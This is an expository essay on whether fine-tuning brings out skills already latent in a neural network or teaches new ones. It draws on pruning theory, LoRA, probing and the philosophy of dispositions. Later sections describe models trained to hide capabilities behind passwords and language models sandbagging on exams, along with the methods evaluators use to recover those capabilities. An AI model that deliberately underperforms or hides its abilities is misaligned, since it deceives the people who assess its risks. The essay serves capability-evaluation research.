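# Whether latent and newly taught capabilities can be told apart in neural networks

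## What does it mean to say that a skill was already in the network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training sets automatically. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a small dataset for one task. It can make a network good at something it did badly before. Researchers call this elicitation if the training brought out a skill the network already had, and teaching, or in some papers creation, if the training gave it a skill it had lacked. People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities want to know which of these happened, because a system that has such an ability but has never been given the right prompt poses a very different risk from a system without it, as the conference paper *Bits That Count* notes.

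A small medical experiment shows how the disagreement arises. The Human Phenotype Ontology is a catalogue of the signs and symptoms of disease that gives each term a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, for the codes of 800 terms. It got 22 right, or 2.8%. They then fine-tuned it on those 800 term-code pairs. After twenty passes through the data, the share had reached 71.9%, counting a term as learned from the first pass after which the model answered correctly.

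Two evaluators could agree on both scores and still disagree about what the second one implies about the original model. One might conclude that the original model did not know the codes, since it failed when asked and the training data contained every answer. The other might reply that the model had already processed a vast amount of text, very likely including medical papers full of such codes, and may have known many of them without producing them on request.

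### Weights, prompts and samples

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It learns to do this in pretraining, when a training program runs it on enormous amounts of text, compares its prediction at each point with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) distinguish pretraining from instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on questions and commands paired with good responses. "Instruct" in the Llama model's name means it has gone through both stages. For the elicitation question, the base model is whatever network existed before the fine-tuning or prompting at issue, so it can be an instruction-tuned model.

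A prompt, the text a user gives the model, leaves every weight unchanged and affects only what the network computes from them on that occasion. The output also depends on how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model with a toy vocabulary of four words continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at 44%, "the" at 33%, "your" at 15% and "that" at 8%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it prints "all" every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so it prints "the" about once in three tries. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less uneven. At a temperature of 1 they are unchanged, and at 0.1 the probability of "all" rises to 95%.

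Now suppose the right answer was "the". Under greedy decoding the model would fail on every attempt and score zero, although a few samples would very probably include the answer. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used greedy decoding for their scores, but to check for such cases they also drew 50 samples per term at a temperature of 1 before fine-tuning. They credited the model with "latent knowledge" of a term if at least one sample was correct. The model learned these terms in 2.9 passes on average, against 11.4 for the rest. It needed about one pass for terms where more than a tenth of the samples had been correct.

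This seems to support the evaluator who thought the model already knew the codes. Random guessing among the ontology's 18,961 concepts would find the right one within 50 tries only about once in 380 attempts, so a correct sample is some evidence that the model already connected the term with its code. It is weaker evidence for very common codes, which a model might print often without connecting them to the term, though latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor of learning speed after the analysis adjusted for how often a code appears in the medical literature. But the model also learned 69.7% of the terms whose correct codes had never appeared in the samples, and since the overall figure was 71.9%, most of the terms it learned must have come from that group. The limit of 50 samples was also arbitrary, and with 500, some of those terms would have been counted as already known.

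Fine-tuning in its full form changes every weight. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A network keeps most of its weights in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and trains a correction to it, so that the matrix in use becomes

W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Hu and colleagues found that an r of one or two was sometimes enough. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size they cite for GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A together hold 24,576 when r is one. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted network initially behaves exactly like the base model.

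On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An adapter that is small compared with the network can still carry a good deal of new material, since 35 megabytes will hold dozens of novels as plain text. Its size therefore doesn't show that it only unlocked something the network already contained.

### Three networks with the same scores

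The medical case mixes hundreds of facts in different states, so an example with simpler histories is easier to reason about. This example and its numbers are invented. Three networks are tested on multiplication written with an unfamiliar symbol, as in "7 ⊛ 6 =", and all three score zero.

Locked multiplied well until its developers trained it to withhold the skill. Untaught can add and handle ordinary text, but its training never involved multiplication. Untrained has random weights, like any network before pretraining. The developers then train all three on solved multiplication problems, stopping each one when it reaches 95% accuracy.

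| Network | State before fine-tuning | Score before | Examples used | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | could multiply, then learned to withhold it | 0% | 10 | 95% |
| Untaught | can add, has never met multiplication | 0% | 10,000 | 95% |
| Untrained | random weights | 0% | 10 million | 95% |

A rule that uses only the scores before and after training must classify all three the same way, because their scores are the same. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability, which is present but doesn't show in ordinary use, can start from exactly the same score as an absent one. Li and Liu (2026) add in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the type of training doesn't settle whether a capability is new either. Supervised fine-tuning,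 which trains the network to imitate worked answers, can add behaviour that the base model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

Most people would still call Locked a case of elicitation. It could multiply last month, and ten examples are hardly enough to teach multiplication, though they may be enough to show what the odd symbol means. Networks like Locked also exist in practice. *The Elicitation Game* experimented on language models that had been deliberately trained to hide capabilities. Untrained is just as clearly a case of teaching. It started with no knowledge of digits, arithmetic or language, and it learned everything it can do from the 10 million examples.

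Untaught is the hardest network to classify. Its earlier training included no multiplication, and it needed a thousand times as much data as Locked, which suggests that it was taught a new skill. But it could already add, multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition, and it needed only a thousandth as much data as Untrained. The example counts rank the networks but don't show where to draw the line between latent and newly taught skills.

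Prompting makes Untaught even harder to classify. Suppose someone tells the base model in a prompt that "7 ⊛ 6" means adding up six sevens, and the model then answers small problems correctly with no change to its weights. A person who counts anything a prompt can achieve as elicitation would have to move Untaught into the same class as Locked. Yet the prompt contained the definition of multiplication, and giving a definition is plainly teaching.

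### Origin, reach and mechanism

The modern form of this debate comes from *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) questioned whether a result about chatbot style carries over to reasoning or to new facts. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues objected that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and proposed their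 own measure.

*LIMA* also infers that a model's knowledge arrived during pretraining from the fact that 1,000 examples were enough to get good answers out. Similar inferences from low effort to early arrival recur throughout this literature. Low effort is some sign of an early arrival, but either can occur without the other, and neither settles what goes on inside the network while it answers. "Was the skill already there?" therefore combines three questions: where the skill's information came from (origin), how easily someone can get the skill out (reach), and what inside the network produces it (mechanism).

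To find out where Locked's skill came from, one would check its training logs, because two networks with identical weights could have acquired the same skill in different ways. Sometimes an experiment can provide evidence instead. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi ran a second test with the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes, in which they fine-tuned a model on 400 terms and held back another 400. Of the held-back terms the model originally got wrong, it got 5.8% right at some point during fine-tuning. The codes are close to arbitrary, so the model could learn almost nothing about the held-back ones from the other 400, and those correct answers probably came from earlier training. A few may be flukes, because the count includes any term that turned correct after any of the twenty passes, but terms with latent knowledge were more likely to become correct. The same inference can't be made for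 the 800 disease terms, because the fine-tuning data included all their answers.

Whether a capability is within a model's reach depends on the means allowed. Li and Liu use the term "accessible support" for the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice within stated limits on things like sampling and search. They count training as elicitation when it makes behaviours within that set more reliable, and as creation when it changes the set. They acknowledge that the set varies with the base model, decoding method, scoring method and computing budget. The test with 50 samples measures reach in this sense, although Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi describe what it finds as information stored in the model's parameters. Evaluators often allow much more than sampling. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* counts fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself as a common elicitation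 method. By that standard, with no cap on the data, even Untrained can reach multiplication.

The mechanism question is about circuits, which are sets of components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. After its ten examples, Locked may be running the same multiplication circuit as before, with only the part that blocked it changed. Untaught might use its old addition circuit repeatedly, or it might have built a new circuit for multiplying or memorised a table of products. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so 10,000 examples are more than enough to list every product if the test covers only those pairs. Any of these versions can score 95%, but the memorised table would fail on three-digit numbers. Measures of how much a network has learned do not necessarily distinguish these mechanisms. Donoway and colleagues measure, in bits, the predictive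 information that training puts into a network, but they state in a footnote that this quantity does not refer to information at the level of internal representations.

The answer to one of these questions can mislead us about the others. If Locked's developers had suppressed the skill so thoroughly that restoring it took a million examples, the skill would still have come from earlier training, and the multiplication circuit might still be intact, but a tester using any modest number of examples would find nothing. Untaught is nearly the reverse when prompted. One sentence is enough to make it multiply, but the rule for multiplying came from that sentence, and only the addition used to carry it out came from pretraining.

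## If a network can learn any skill, is every skill latent in it?

With no limit on training data, even Untrained, the invented network with random weights, learns to multiply. If a skill counts as latent whenever something could have brought it out, then multiplication was latent in Untrained, and so was every other skill that a network of its size can learn. The triviality objection is that "latent" then applies to every learnable skill, so an evaluator who reports that a dangerous skill was latent has told us nothing about the network.

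People can argue for the objection in four ways, based on how language models assign probabilities, what random networks contain, how far a prompt can steer a network, or the idea of a disposition. These arguments rest on different facts and need separate replies.

### Every answer has some probability

A language model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. A power of e is always positive, so every token, and therefore every sequence of tokens, has a probability above zero. The model's possible outputs therefore include a correct proof of any theorem that has one short enough to write down.

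A formula from Li and Liu makes this argument sharper, although they use it for a different purpose. They consider reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is a common set-up. Let p₀(y) be the base model's probability for a response y, R(y) the reward for that response, and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible result of training is then the distribution

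q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Now choose any target distribution q whatever. Setting R(y) = β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) produces it exactly, provided p₀(y) is never zero where q(y) is positive. So one can describe any outcome of training, however novel it looks, as a reweighting of answers that the base model could already give.

The sizes of the numbers spoil this. Suppose the correct answer is 100 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 1 in 50,000. The whole answer then has a probability of

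(1/50,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

A machine drawing a trillion samples a second since the Big Bang would have drawn about 4 × 10²⁹ by now. A model with a 50,000-token vocabulary that assigned every token equal probability would give each one a probability of 1 in 50,000. It would give the correct answer the same probability as any wrong answer or gibberish of the same length. The nonzero probability comes from softmax, so an untrained network would also assign one.

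We can also count how much information the trainer has to supply. Singling out one string among 50,000¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes 100 × log₂ 50,000, or about 1,561 bits, exactly as many as writing the answer down from scratch. If a model instead gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the whole answer comes up about once in 38,000 samples, and singling it out takes only about 15 bits. Both answers are possible, but the trainer supplies all the information for the first and very little for the second, because the model already contains nearly all of it.

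Li and Liu call strict mathematical support, which includes everything with a nonzero probability, too weak for judging capabilities, so they use accessible support, with its stated limits, instead. Their reweighting formula breaks down only where p₀(y) is zero. Softmax never assigns zero probability, so the formula can't identify where creation begins.

### Good networks inside random ones

The most striking evidence for the objection comes from work on random networks. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) took an image-recognition network called Wide ResNet-50, set its 69 million weights at random, and left them unchanged. They used training only to choose which weights to switch off. Their algorithm gives each weight a score, runs the network with just the top-scoring 30% in each layer, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent,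 the standard method of training. A weight that is off can be switched back on if its score rises.

The surviving 20.6 million random weights classified 73.3% of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand categories. ResNet-34, which is smaller than the full random network and has 21.8 million weights, reaches the same accuracy when trained in the normal way. A random network with all its weights switched on produces random outputs.

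The effect also occurs in text. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) found subnetworks that can translate inside a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with random weights. One scored 29.45 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, on the IWSLT14 benchmark. When they gave the network a pretrained embedding layer, which converts tokens into lists of numbers, the score rose to 34.14, or 98% of a small trained transformer's score.

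In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved that for any target network with bounded weights, a random network twice as deep and sufficiently wide contains, with high probability, a subnetwork that closely matches it. The subnetwork's output stays within a chosen error of the target's on every input of bounded size. The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target and the precision. Since ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function, pruned random networks can too.

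The image classifier may not have been in the random network before anyone looked for it, because the mask, the list of which weights to keep, has ample room for what an ordinary network would have stored in its weights. Choosing 30% of 69 million weights allows about 2 to the power of 61 million different masks, so a mask can hold up to 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. The labels of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images come to about 13 million bits.

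The 61 million is only an upper limit, because many different masks may work about equally well. If one mask in 2ᵏ works, picking a good one takes k bits. The experiment doesn't measure k. But Ramanujan and colleagues' informal argument for why good subnetworks exist assumes that any given subnetwork has an extremely small chance of working, and that the enormous number of subnetworks makes up for this. That suggests a large k.

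Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, show how a mask can encode a skill. Suppose a trained network has a weight of 0.24, and the random network has 0.48, 0.11, −0.35, 0.62 and −0.79 in its place. A mask that keeps the first three numbers and switches off the others gives a sum of 0.24. Pensia and colleagues proved that the number of random values needed per weight grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. They then took a trained digit recogniser with 397,000 weights and rebuilt each weight by choosing which of about 21 random numbers to add together, aiming for an error of at most 0.01. The copy kept the original's accuracy of 97.19%.

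The ability to recognise digits came from a network that already had it, which the procedure copied weight by weight, and not from the random numbers. For each weight, the mask had 21 on/off choices, while stating a number between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 takes fewer than seven bits. The random numbers worked like the letters of an alphabet, which can spell any text because a writer chooses their order.

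Pensia and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the size of the random network by counting. Pruning can produce every target network of some kind only if there are at least as many masks as distinguishable targets. This is why we learn so little about the random network from the existence of a good subnetwork. With different masks, the same random weights yield an excellent image classifier or one that gets every image wrong.

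Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, come close to testing this directly. They kept a single random network and learned a separate mask for each of 2,500 tasks. In each task, the network had to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a different fixed order. The random weights were the same for every task, so they can't explain why the network handled one shuffling rather than another. Each mask also depends on the network, because it works only with the random weights it was learned for. But one can draw new random weights and learn a new mask for them, which is hardly possible with a skill that only a particular network has.

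Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) argue in *No Free Prune* that a mask learned from data is really a set of yes/no parameters. They therefore count a pruned network's effective parameters as the number of surviving weights plus the mutual information between the mask and the training data, meaning the number of bits the mask reveals about the data. Their theorem concerns networks that fit noisy data smoothly, and they propose rather than prove that masks found through training have high mutual information with the data. Their proposal fits the otherwise puzzling finding that masks chosen before any training barely outperform random ones once the surviving weights are trained. Researchers find good masks mainly by training on the task.

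At some point, choosing among random weights becomes the same as training. The method in *Slot Machines* (2021) gives each connection a few fixed random values and learns which one to use. With eight values, a six-layer network beat the same network trained normally on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark. Choosing among eight values sets three bits per connection, so it amounts to training a network with coarse weights. Malach and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorem that pruning a random network is as powerful as optimising its weights. They also show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find the best subnetwork. Random-subnetwork results are good evidence that masks are a powerful way to train, but they don't show that training was unnecessary.

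### Steering a frozen network

A critic might reply that masks alter the network, and that the real test is what it can do unaltered. If the right prompt could make a frozen network compute anything, every skill would seem to be latent in it.

*On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) surveys proofs of this kind and presents one as showing that a pretrained model can approximate any continuous function on sequences, given the right prefix. A prefix is a set of extra vectors fed to the network's attention layers, and it need not correspond to any text. A single attention head, the unit that sets how much weight each token gets, is enough for this approximation.

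The word "pretrained" can mislead here, because the earlier results, including one by Petrov and colleagues from 2024, rely on particular weights. Hsu and Lai (2026) point out in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that training isn't guaranteed to find such weights or come near them. The architecture can be specially constructed too. For example, a theorem in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves that a suitable eight-layer transformer exists if a standard component of its first layer is replaced with a function designed for approximation. We therefore can't infer from these results what a prompt could make Llama or GPT-3 do.

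Hsu and Lai do not need specially chosen weights, and their result is the most useful one here because it shows where the skill comes from. They put a "soft prompt", again a list of vectors that need not match any words, in front of the input to a transformer with one attention layer and random weights. With probability one, every function in a broad class has a soft prompt that makes the network approximate it. The class is roughly the functions whose output changes gradually with the input.

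The method starts from n examples of the target function, each an input xᵢ with its output yᵢ. A classical way to estimate the function at a new point x is to average the known outputs, giving more weight to examples close to x:

f(x) ≈ Σ yᵢ · exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²),

where h sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. An attention layer also computes a weighted average, and softmax gives its weights the same form, an exponential divided by a sum of exponentials. Hsu and Lai therefore solve a set of linear equations for prompt vectors that make the two formulas match. Each vector encodes one example. One unwanted term remains, because the input also attends to itself, and they make it negligible by raising the scores of the prompt vectors.

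The prompt is thus an encoded table of the function's values, and the network looks up the nearest entries and averages them. For the best-behaved functions in the class, on a ten-dimensional set of inputs, halving the error bound takes about 64 times as many prompt vectors. Hsu and Lai correctly conclude that pretraining is optional in this setting, but all the information about the target function is in the prompt. We also can't infer what a particular network learned from a result that holds for almost every random network.

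Ordinary text prompts are far more limited. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits. A prompt needs a million bits to be able to force any chosen pattern of answers to a million yes/no questions, so it must be at least 64,000 tokens long, whatever the network. If a twenty-word prompt leads to a million correct answers, and no short rule generates those answers, nearly all the information must have been in the network.

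Adapters allow a version of the argument that takes one line of algebra. Recall that LoRA replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA. If r, the inner dimension of B and A, is as large as the smaller side of W₀, then BA can be any matrix of that shape. So pick a matrix W* from some other network and set BA = W* − W₀. The adapted matrix is

W₀ + (W* − W₀) = W*.

Doing this for every matrix and copying over any remaining weights turns the base network into the other network. The base network contributes nothing to the result, because W₀ cancels out. For the matrix with 12,288 rows in the earlier example, B and A together would need about 302 million numbers, twice as many as the matrix they modify. The rank-one adapter, with 24,576 numbers, can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible changes to that matrix. So whether "an adapter can produce it" means anything depends on how big the adapter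 is allowed to be.

### The disposition to learn

The last argument relies on an analogy rather than a theorem. A grain of salt that has never touched water is still soluble, because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. In the same way, Untrained would multiply if someone trained it on 10 million solved problems, and this was already true before anyone did. Locked also needs its ten examples before it will multiply. If ten examples can count as the trigger of a disposition, the argument goes, then ten million can too.

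The premise is correct, since Untrained did have a disposition to become a multiplier under that training, but it had many other dispositions too. If all 10 million examples had given the product plus one, it would have learned to answer 43 to "7 ⊛ 6" about as easily as it learned to answer 42. The examples determined which of the two it learned. Solubility is different because nothing in the water specifies what dissolving consists of.

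With only ten examples, much more has to come from the network. Ten examples can't list the 8,100 products of two-digit numbers, so if Locked gets 95% of them right afterwards, most of those answers depend on something beyond the examples. Suppose the examples had instead given the product plus one, and Locked had then answered 43 to "7 ⊛ 6" and 73 to "8 ⊛ 9", two problems that weren't in the examples. It would still have had to multiply the numbers before adding one.

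However, examples alone never determine the answers to new problems. How a network extends a pattern also depends on its design and the learning algorithm, and neither is a skill the base model had acquired. An evaluator can control for them by training a randomly initialised network of the same design on the same ten examples. If that network fails, as Untrained surely would, the examples and the learning algorithm weren't enough, and the difference must lie in Locked's weights. The disposition argument leaves out this comparison because it counts the network and its training as one system. The comparison is still useful, just as it is useful to know whether a particular adult speaks Finnish even though a newborn child has the capacity to learn it.

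### What a strong enough probe finds

Researchers who study the inside of language models ran into a similar problem. To find out whether a network represents which words are verbs, for example, they record its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a sentence) and train a small second model, called a probe, to predict the verbs from these activations. If the probe succeeds, the network may have represented verbs already, or the probe may have learned to recognise them itself.

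A very powerful probe can't show whether a skill is latent in a network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Sutter and colleagues, note that a transformer with real-valued internal states never maps two different inputs to the same state, so its activations preserve everything in the input. A probe of unlimited power could in principle recover the original sentence and do the whole task itself, so it would find any property that can be worked out from the text. This is the triviality objection applied to representations. Researchers responded by asking which information is easy to extract.

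In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. The experimenter assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "run" might be in class 3 and "table" in class 7, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned them in pretraining, since the experimenter invented them afterwards. If the probe does well anyway, it has memorised the labels itself, and the original probe's success with verbs is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang recommended measuring the gap between the scores on the real task and the control task, which they called selectivity.

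The same check would work for fine-tuning. In the earlier medical experiment, an evaluator could shuffle the codes among the 800 disease terms, so that each term gets a wrong one, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the shuffled pairs. If the model learned the false codes as quickly as the true ones, its speed on the true ones would not be evidence that it knew them before fine-tuning.

Control tasks have a weakness that matters more for skills than for facts. Random labels have no pattern, so a probe or an adapter has to learn them one at a time. Multiplication has a rule, which the probe or adapter might learn from a modest number of examples while failing badly on random labels. A wide gap between the real task and the control therefore doesn't prove that the network already had the skill, because the skill may just be easier to learn than random labels. A randomly initialised network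 is a useful second control because it shows how well the real task can be learned without pretraining.

### Requirements for a usable definition

The objection succeeds if "latent" means that some intervention could make the network perform the skill, with no limit on the intervention, because the word then excludes nothing. But skills can still differ in how latent they are, just as cities differ in how near they are even though one could walk to any of them given enough time. The objector can reply that any limit will be arbitrary, and this has some force. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who measure how long a program must be to adapt a model to a task, say there seems to be no principled way to pick a single length and score at which adaptation counts as superficial. However, even an arbitrary limit, once stated, separates some skills from others, and people can argue about whether it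 suits the purpose.

A usable definition of "latent" therefore has to exclude some skills that the network could learn. It should let us say that multiplication wasn't latent in Untrained, even though training eventually produced it.

The quickest way to achieve this is to count only what a network does when asked in the ordinary way, but that excludes too much. Locked would then count as lacking multiplication, no skill would count as latent, and evaluators would have no word for the hidden skills they worry about. So the definition must also cover some skills that a network has not demonstrated.

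Those two conditions aren't enough. Suppose we call a skill latent if some prompt of at most 500 tokens brings it out. This excludes plenty of learnable skills and includes skills that the network doesn't ordinarily show. But if the test has fifty questions with one-word answers, the prompt can list all the answers, and a network that can merely copy from its prompt would count as having a latent skill in toxicology or tax law. The definition must also exclude whatever the intervention supplied.

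Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a similar subtraction to define how much information a model contains about a task. They take the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score without the model and subtract the length of the shortest program that reaches it with access to the model's weights. A random network should contain almost no information by this measure, because a program that relied on a mask would have to include the mask.

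"Supplied" is harder to define when the intervention is short. A password that makes Locked multiply contains no arithmetic, yet the one-sentence definition that makes Untaught multiply may be hardly longer. If only length matters, multiplication was about as latent in Untaught as in Locked. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to consider the content of the added bits as well as their number.

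## Is a skill present if the network would succeed on trying?

A person who speaks Finnish keeps that ability while she is asleep or speaking English. One view, which goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore, is that she has it because she would speak Finnish if she tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this conditional analysis to neural networks and hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On this account, a network could have a skill that it doesn't show because it isn't trying, but it would lack any skill at which its attempts would fail.

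Part of the idea is in Aristotle's *On the Soul*, which separates two ways of being a potential knower. Any human being can become literate, because humans are the kind of creature that learns. Someone who has already learned grammar can use it whenever she wants, if nothing external prevents her. A child must first change by learning, whereas the grammarian doesn't change in that way when she starts to use her knowledge. The network Untrained, which has random weights, is like the child, while Locked, which its developers trained to withhold multiplication, is more like a grammarian who is keeping quiet.

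### Trying without intentions

Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task best explains the output. For example, a model's answer counts as an attempt at addition if aiming at addition explains it better than alternatives such as copying a number from the prompt or guessing. Using this definition doesn't require settling whether networks have intentions.

One proposed test for whether a model is attempting a task has two conditions. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, while asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt began with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model would still answer 57 after the switch to 24, so its original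 answer wasn't an attempt at addition, even though it was correct. A wrong answer can pass the test, because a model that always answers one too high still responds to the numbers and ignores the wording.

The full definition holds the model's weights and architecture fixed and varies everything else, including the prompt and the method of sampling tokens. Harding and Sharadin call these variable factors background conditions. A model can do a task if, under at least one set of background conditions, its attempts reliably succeed across a range of problems. To check this, an evaluator runs many problems under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that weren't attempts, and scores the rest.

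"Reliably" excludes luck. A program that picks every token at random could print any correct answer, but Harding and Sharadin say very few claims about its abilities are true. They give no general success rate for reliability, since the right one depends on the task. Even one situation in which a model produces hate speech may be a concern.

Harding and Sharadin also advise caution when a model attempts a task on only a narrow range of problems, but they don't set a minimum number of attempts, which the definition needs. A network that never attempts multiplication has no failed attempts, so on a literal reading of the definition it can multiply. By the same reasoning, an untrained network that prints noise would be able to do everything.

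On Harding and Sharadin's account, a low benchmark score shows only that the model failed under the conditions of that test, so comparing two models on the same prompt can be unfair. Evaluators should look for the prompt that works best for each model, and distinguish how often a model attempts a task from how often its attempts succeed. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, mostly makes models less likely to attempt harmful tasks, without changing how often their attempts succeed. By contrast, asking a model to write out its reasoning raises its success rate without affecting whether it tries.

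### Masks and finks

Philosophers know several ways in which such conditionals can fail. One is a mask, which leaves a disposition in place but blocks its effect. A glass in thick bubble wrap is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. Harding and Sharadin's example is a perfect content filter that stops every harmful answer before the user sees it. They say the model keeps its general ability to produce such answers but lacks the specific ability to do so in that deployment. In the same way, a baseball player who can hit home runs may be unable to hit one off the next pitch.

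The lock in a locked model resembles a mask such as a content filter, except that it is part of the network. An engineer can remove a content filter without changing any weights, but has to change the weights to remove the lock permanently.

A fink is more troublesome because it changes the disposition at the moment of the test. C. B. Martin introduced the idea in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994). He imagined a dead wire connected to a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. The wire is dead, yet current would flow if a conductor touched it. If the device instead cuts the power on contact, a live wire fails the same test.

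Fine-tuning can act as a fink, which changes a disposition when someone tests for it. If an evaluator trains Untaught on 10,000 solved problems to find out whether it can multiply, the training changes the weights the question was about. The network then multiplies, just as Martin's wire carries current once it is tested. Other finks remove a disposition, as do the "self-destructing" models that researchers have proposed to thwart fine-tuning.

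David Lewis offered a repair in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it now has some intrinsic property that, if retained for long enough during the test, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. The dead wire has no such property, because the current depends on a change that the device makes.

Whether fine-tuning can test for a skill the network already had depends on which property must stay the same. If it is the complete set of weights, fine-tuning can never test the base model directly, because it changes them. Harding and Sharadin accept this and treat the fine-tuned network as a second model. They add in a footnote that if fine-tuning succeeds with very little computation compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the first model already had the ability. If the property is something smaller, such as a multiplication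 circuit, fine-tuning can be a fair test provided the circuit survives and produces the answers. Fine-tuning Locked on ten examples might make it use such a circuit, but the scores before and after wouldn't show whether this had happened.

### What each intervention leaves fixed

A prompt changes neither the weights nor the rule by which the network turns inputs into outputs. Activation steering changes the intermediate values the network computes as it runs, typically by adding a vector to a layer's output. The weights stay the same, but the network gives different outputs for the same inputs. Fine-tuning also changes the weights.

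Harding and Sharadin's definition leaves unclear whether a steered model is still the same model. They identify a model by its weights and architecture, or "in other words" by the function it computes, but steering changes the function without changing the weights or architecture. The difference between steering and fine-tuning is also smaller than it looks. Many layers end by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a bias, to their result. Adding the same steering vector at every token has the same effect as adding it to the bias, which is part of the weights. Knowing whether the weights were changed is therefore a poor guide to whether the skill was already there. It is more useful to ask whether the intervention could have supplied the answers.

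Some interventions clearly couldn't teach a network a new skill. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They gave language models a prompt with an incentive to answer exam questions wrongly, and compared the activity of the attention heads under this prompt and an honest one. They then picked heads whose activity had become less correlated with that of their usual group, and set the output of those heads to zero at the last token of the prompt.

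Llama-3.3-70B scored 16.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when prompted to underperform. Adding five solved questions to the prompt raised the score to 20.0%, and switching off the selected heads as well raised it to 47.1%. Switching off randomly chosen heads gave inconsistent gains. A mask found by training on correct answers can itself encode a skill, as the work on random networks showed. Here the heads were ranked without using correct answers, so the mask could not encode those answers except through a few tuned settings, and the recovered knowledge must have come from the rest of the network.

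### Networks with a skill hidden on purpose

To test how well elicitation methods work, researchers need networks whose hidden skills they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such networks in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. For coding, they trained a capable model with 7 billion weights to write good code when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, otherwise. They did the same for mathematics, for finding faults in code, and for MMLU.

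They then tried to recover the skill without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred answers, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Putting solved examples in the prompt didn't help, and the only guessed passwords that worked were very close to the real one.

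How fine-tuning generalises is better evidence of a hidden skill than how few examples it needs. Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and on MMLU, unlocking spread between subjects to some extent even when each had its own password. Answers in algebra contain little geometry, so the network must have learned its geometry elsewhere. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned on the weak model's poor answers, and accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers can hardly have taught the network to outperform them.

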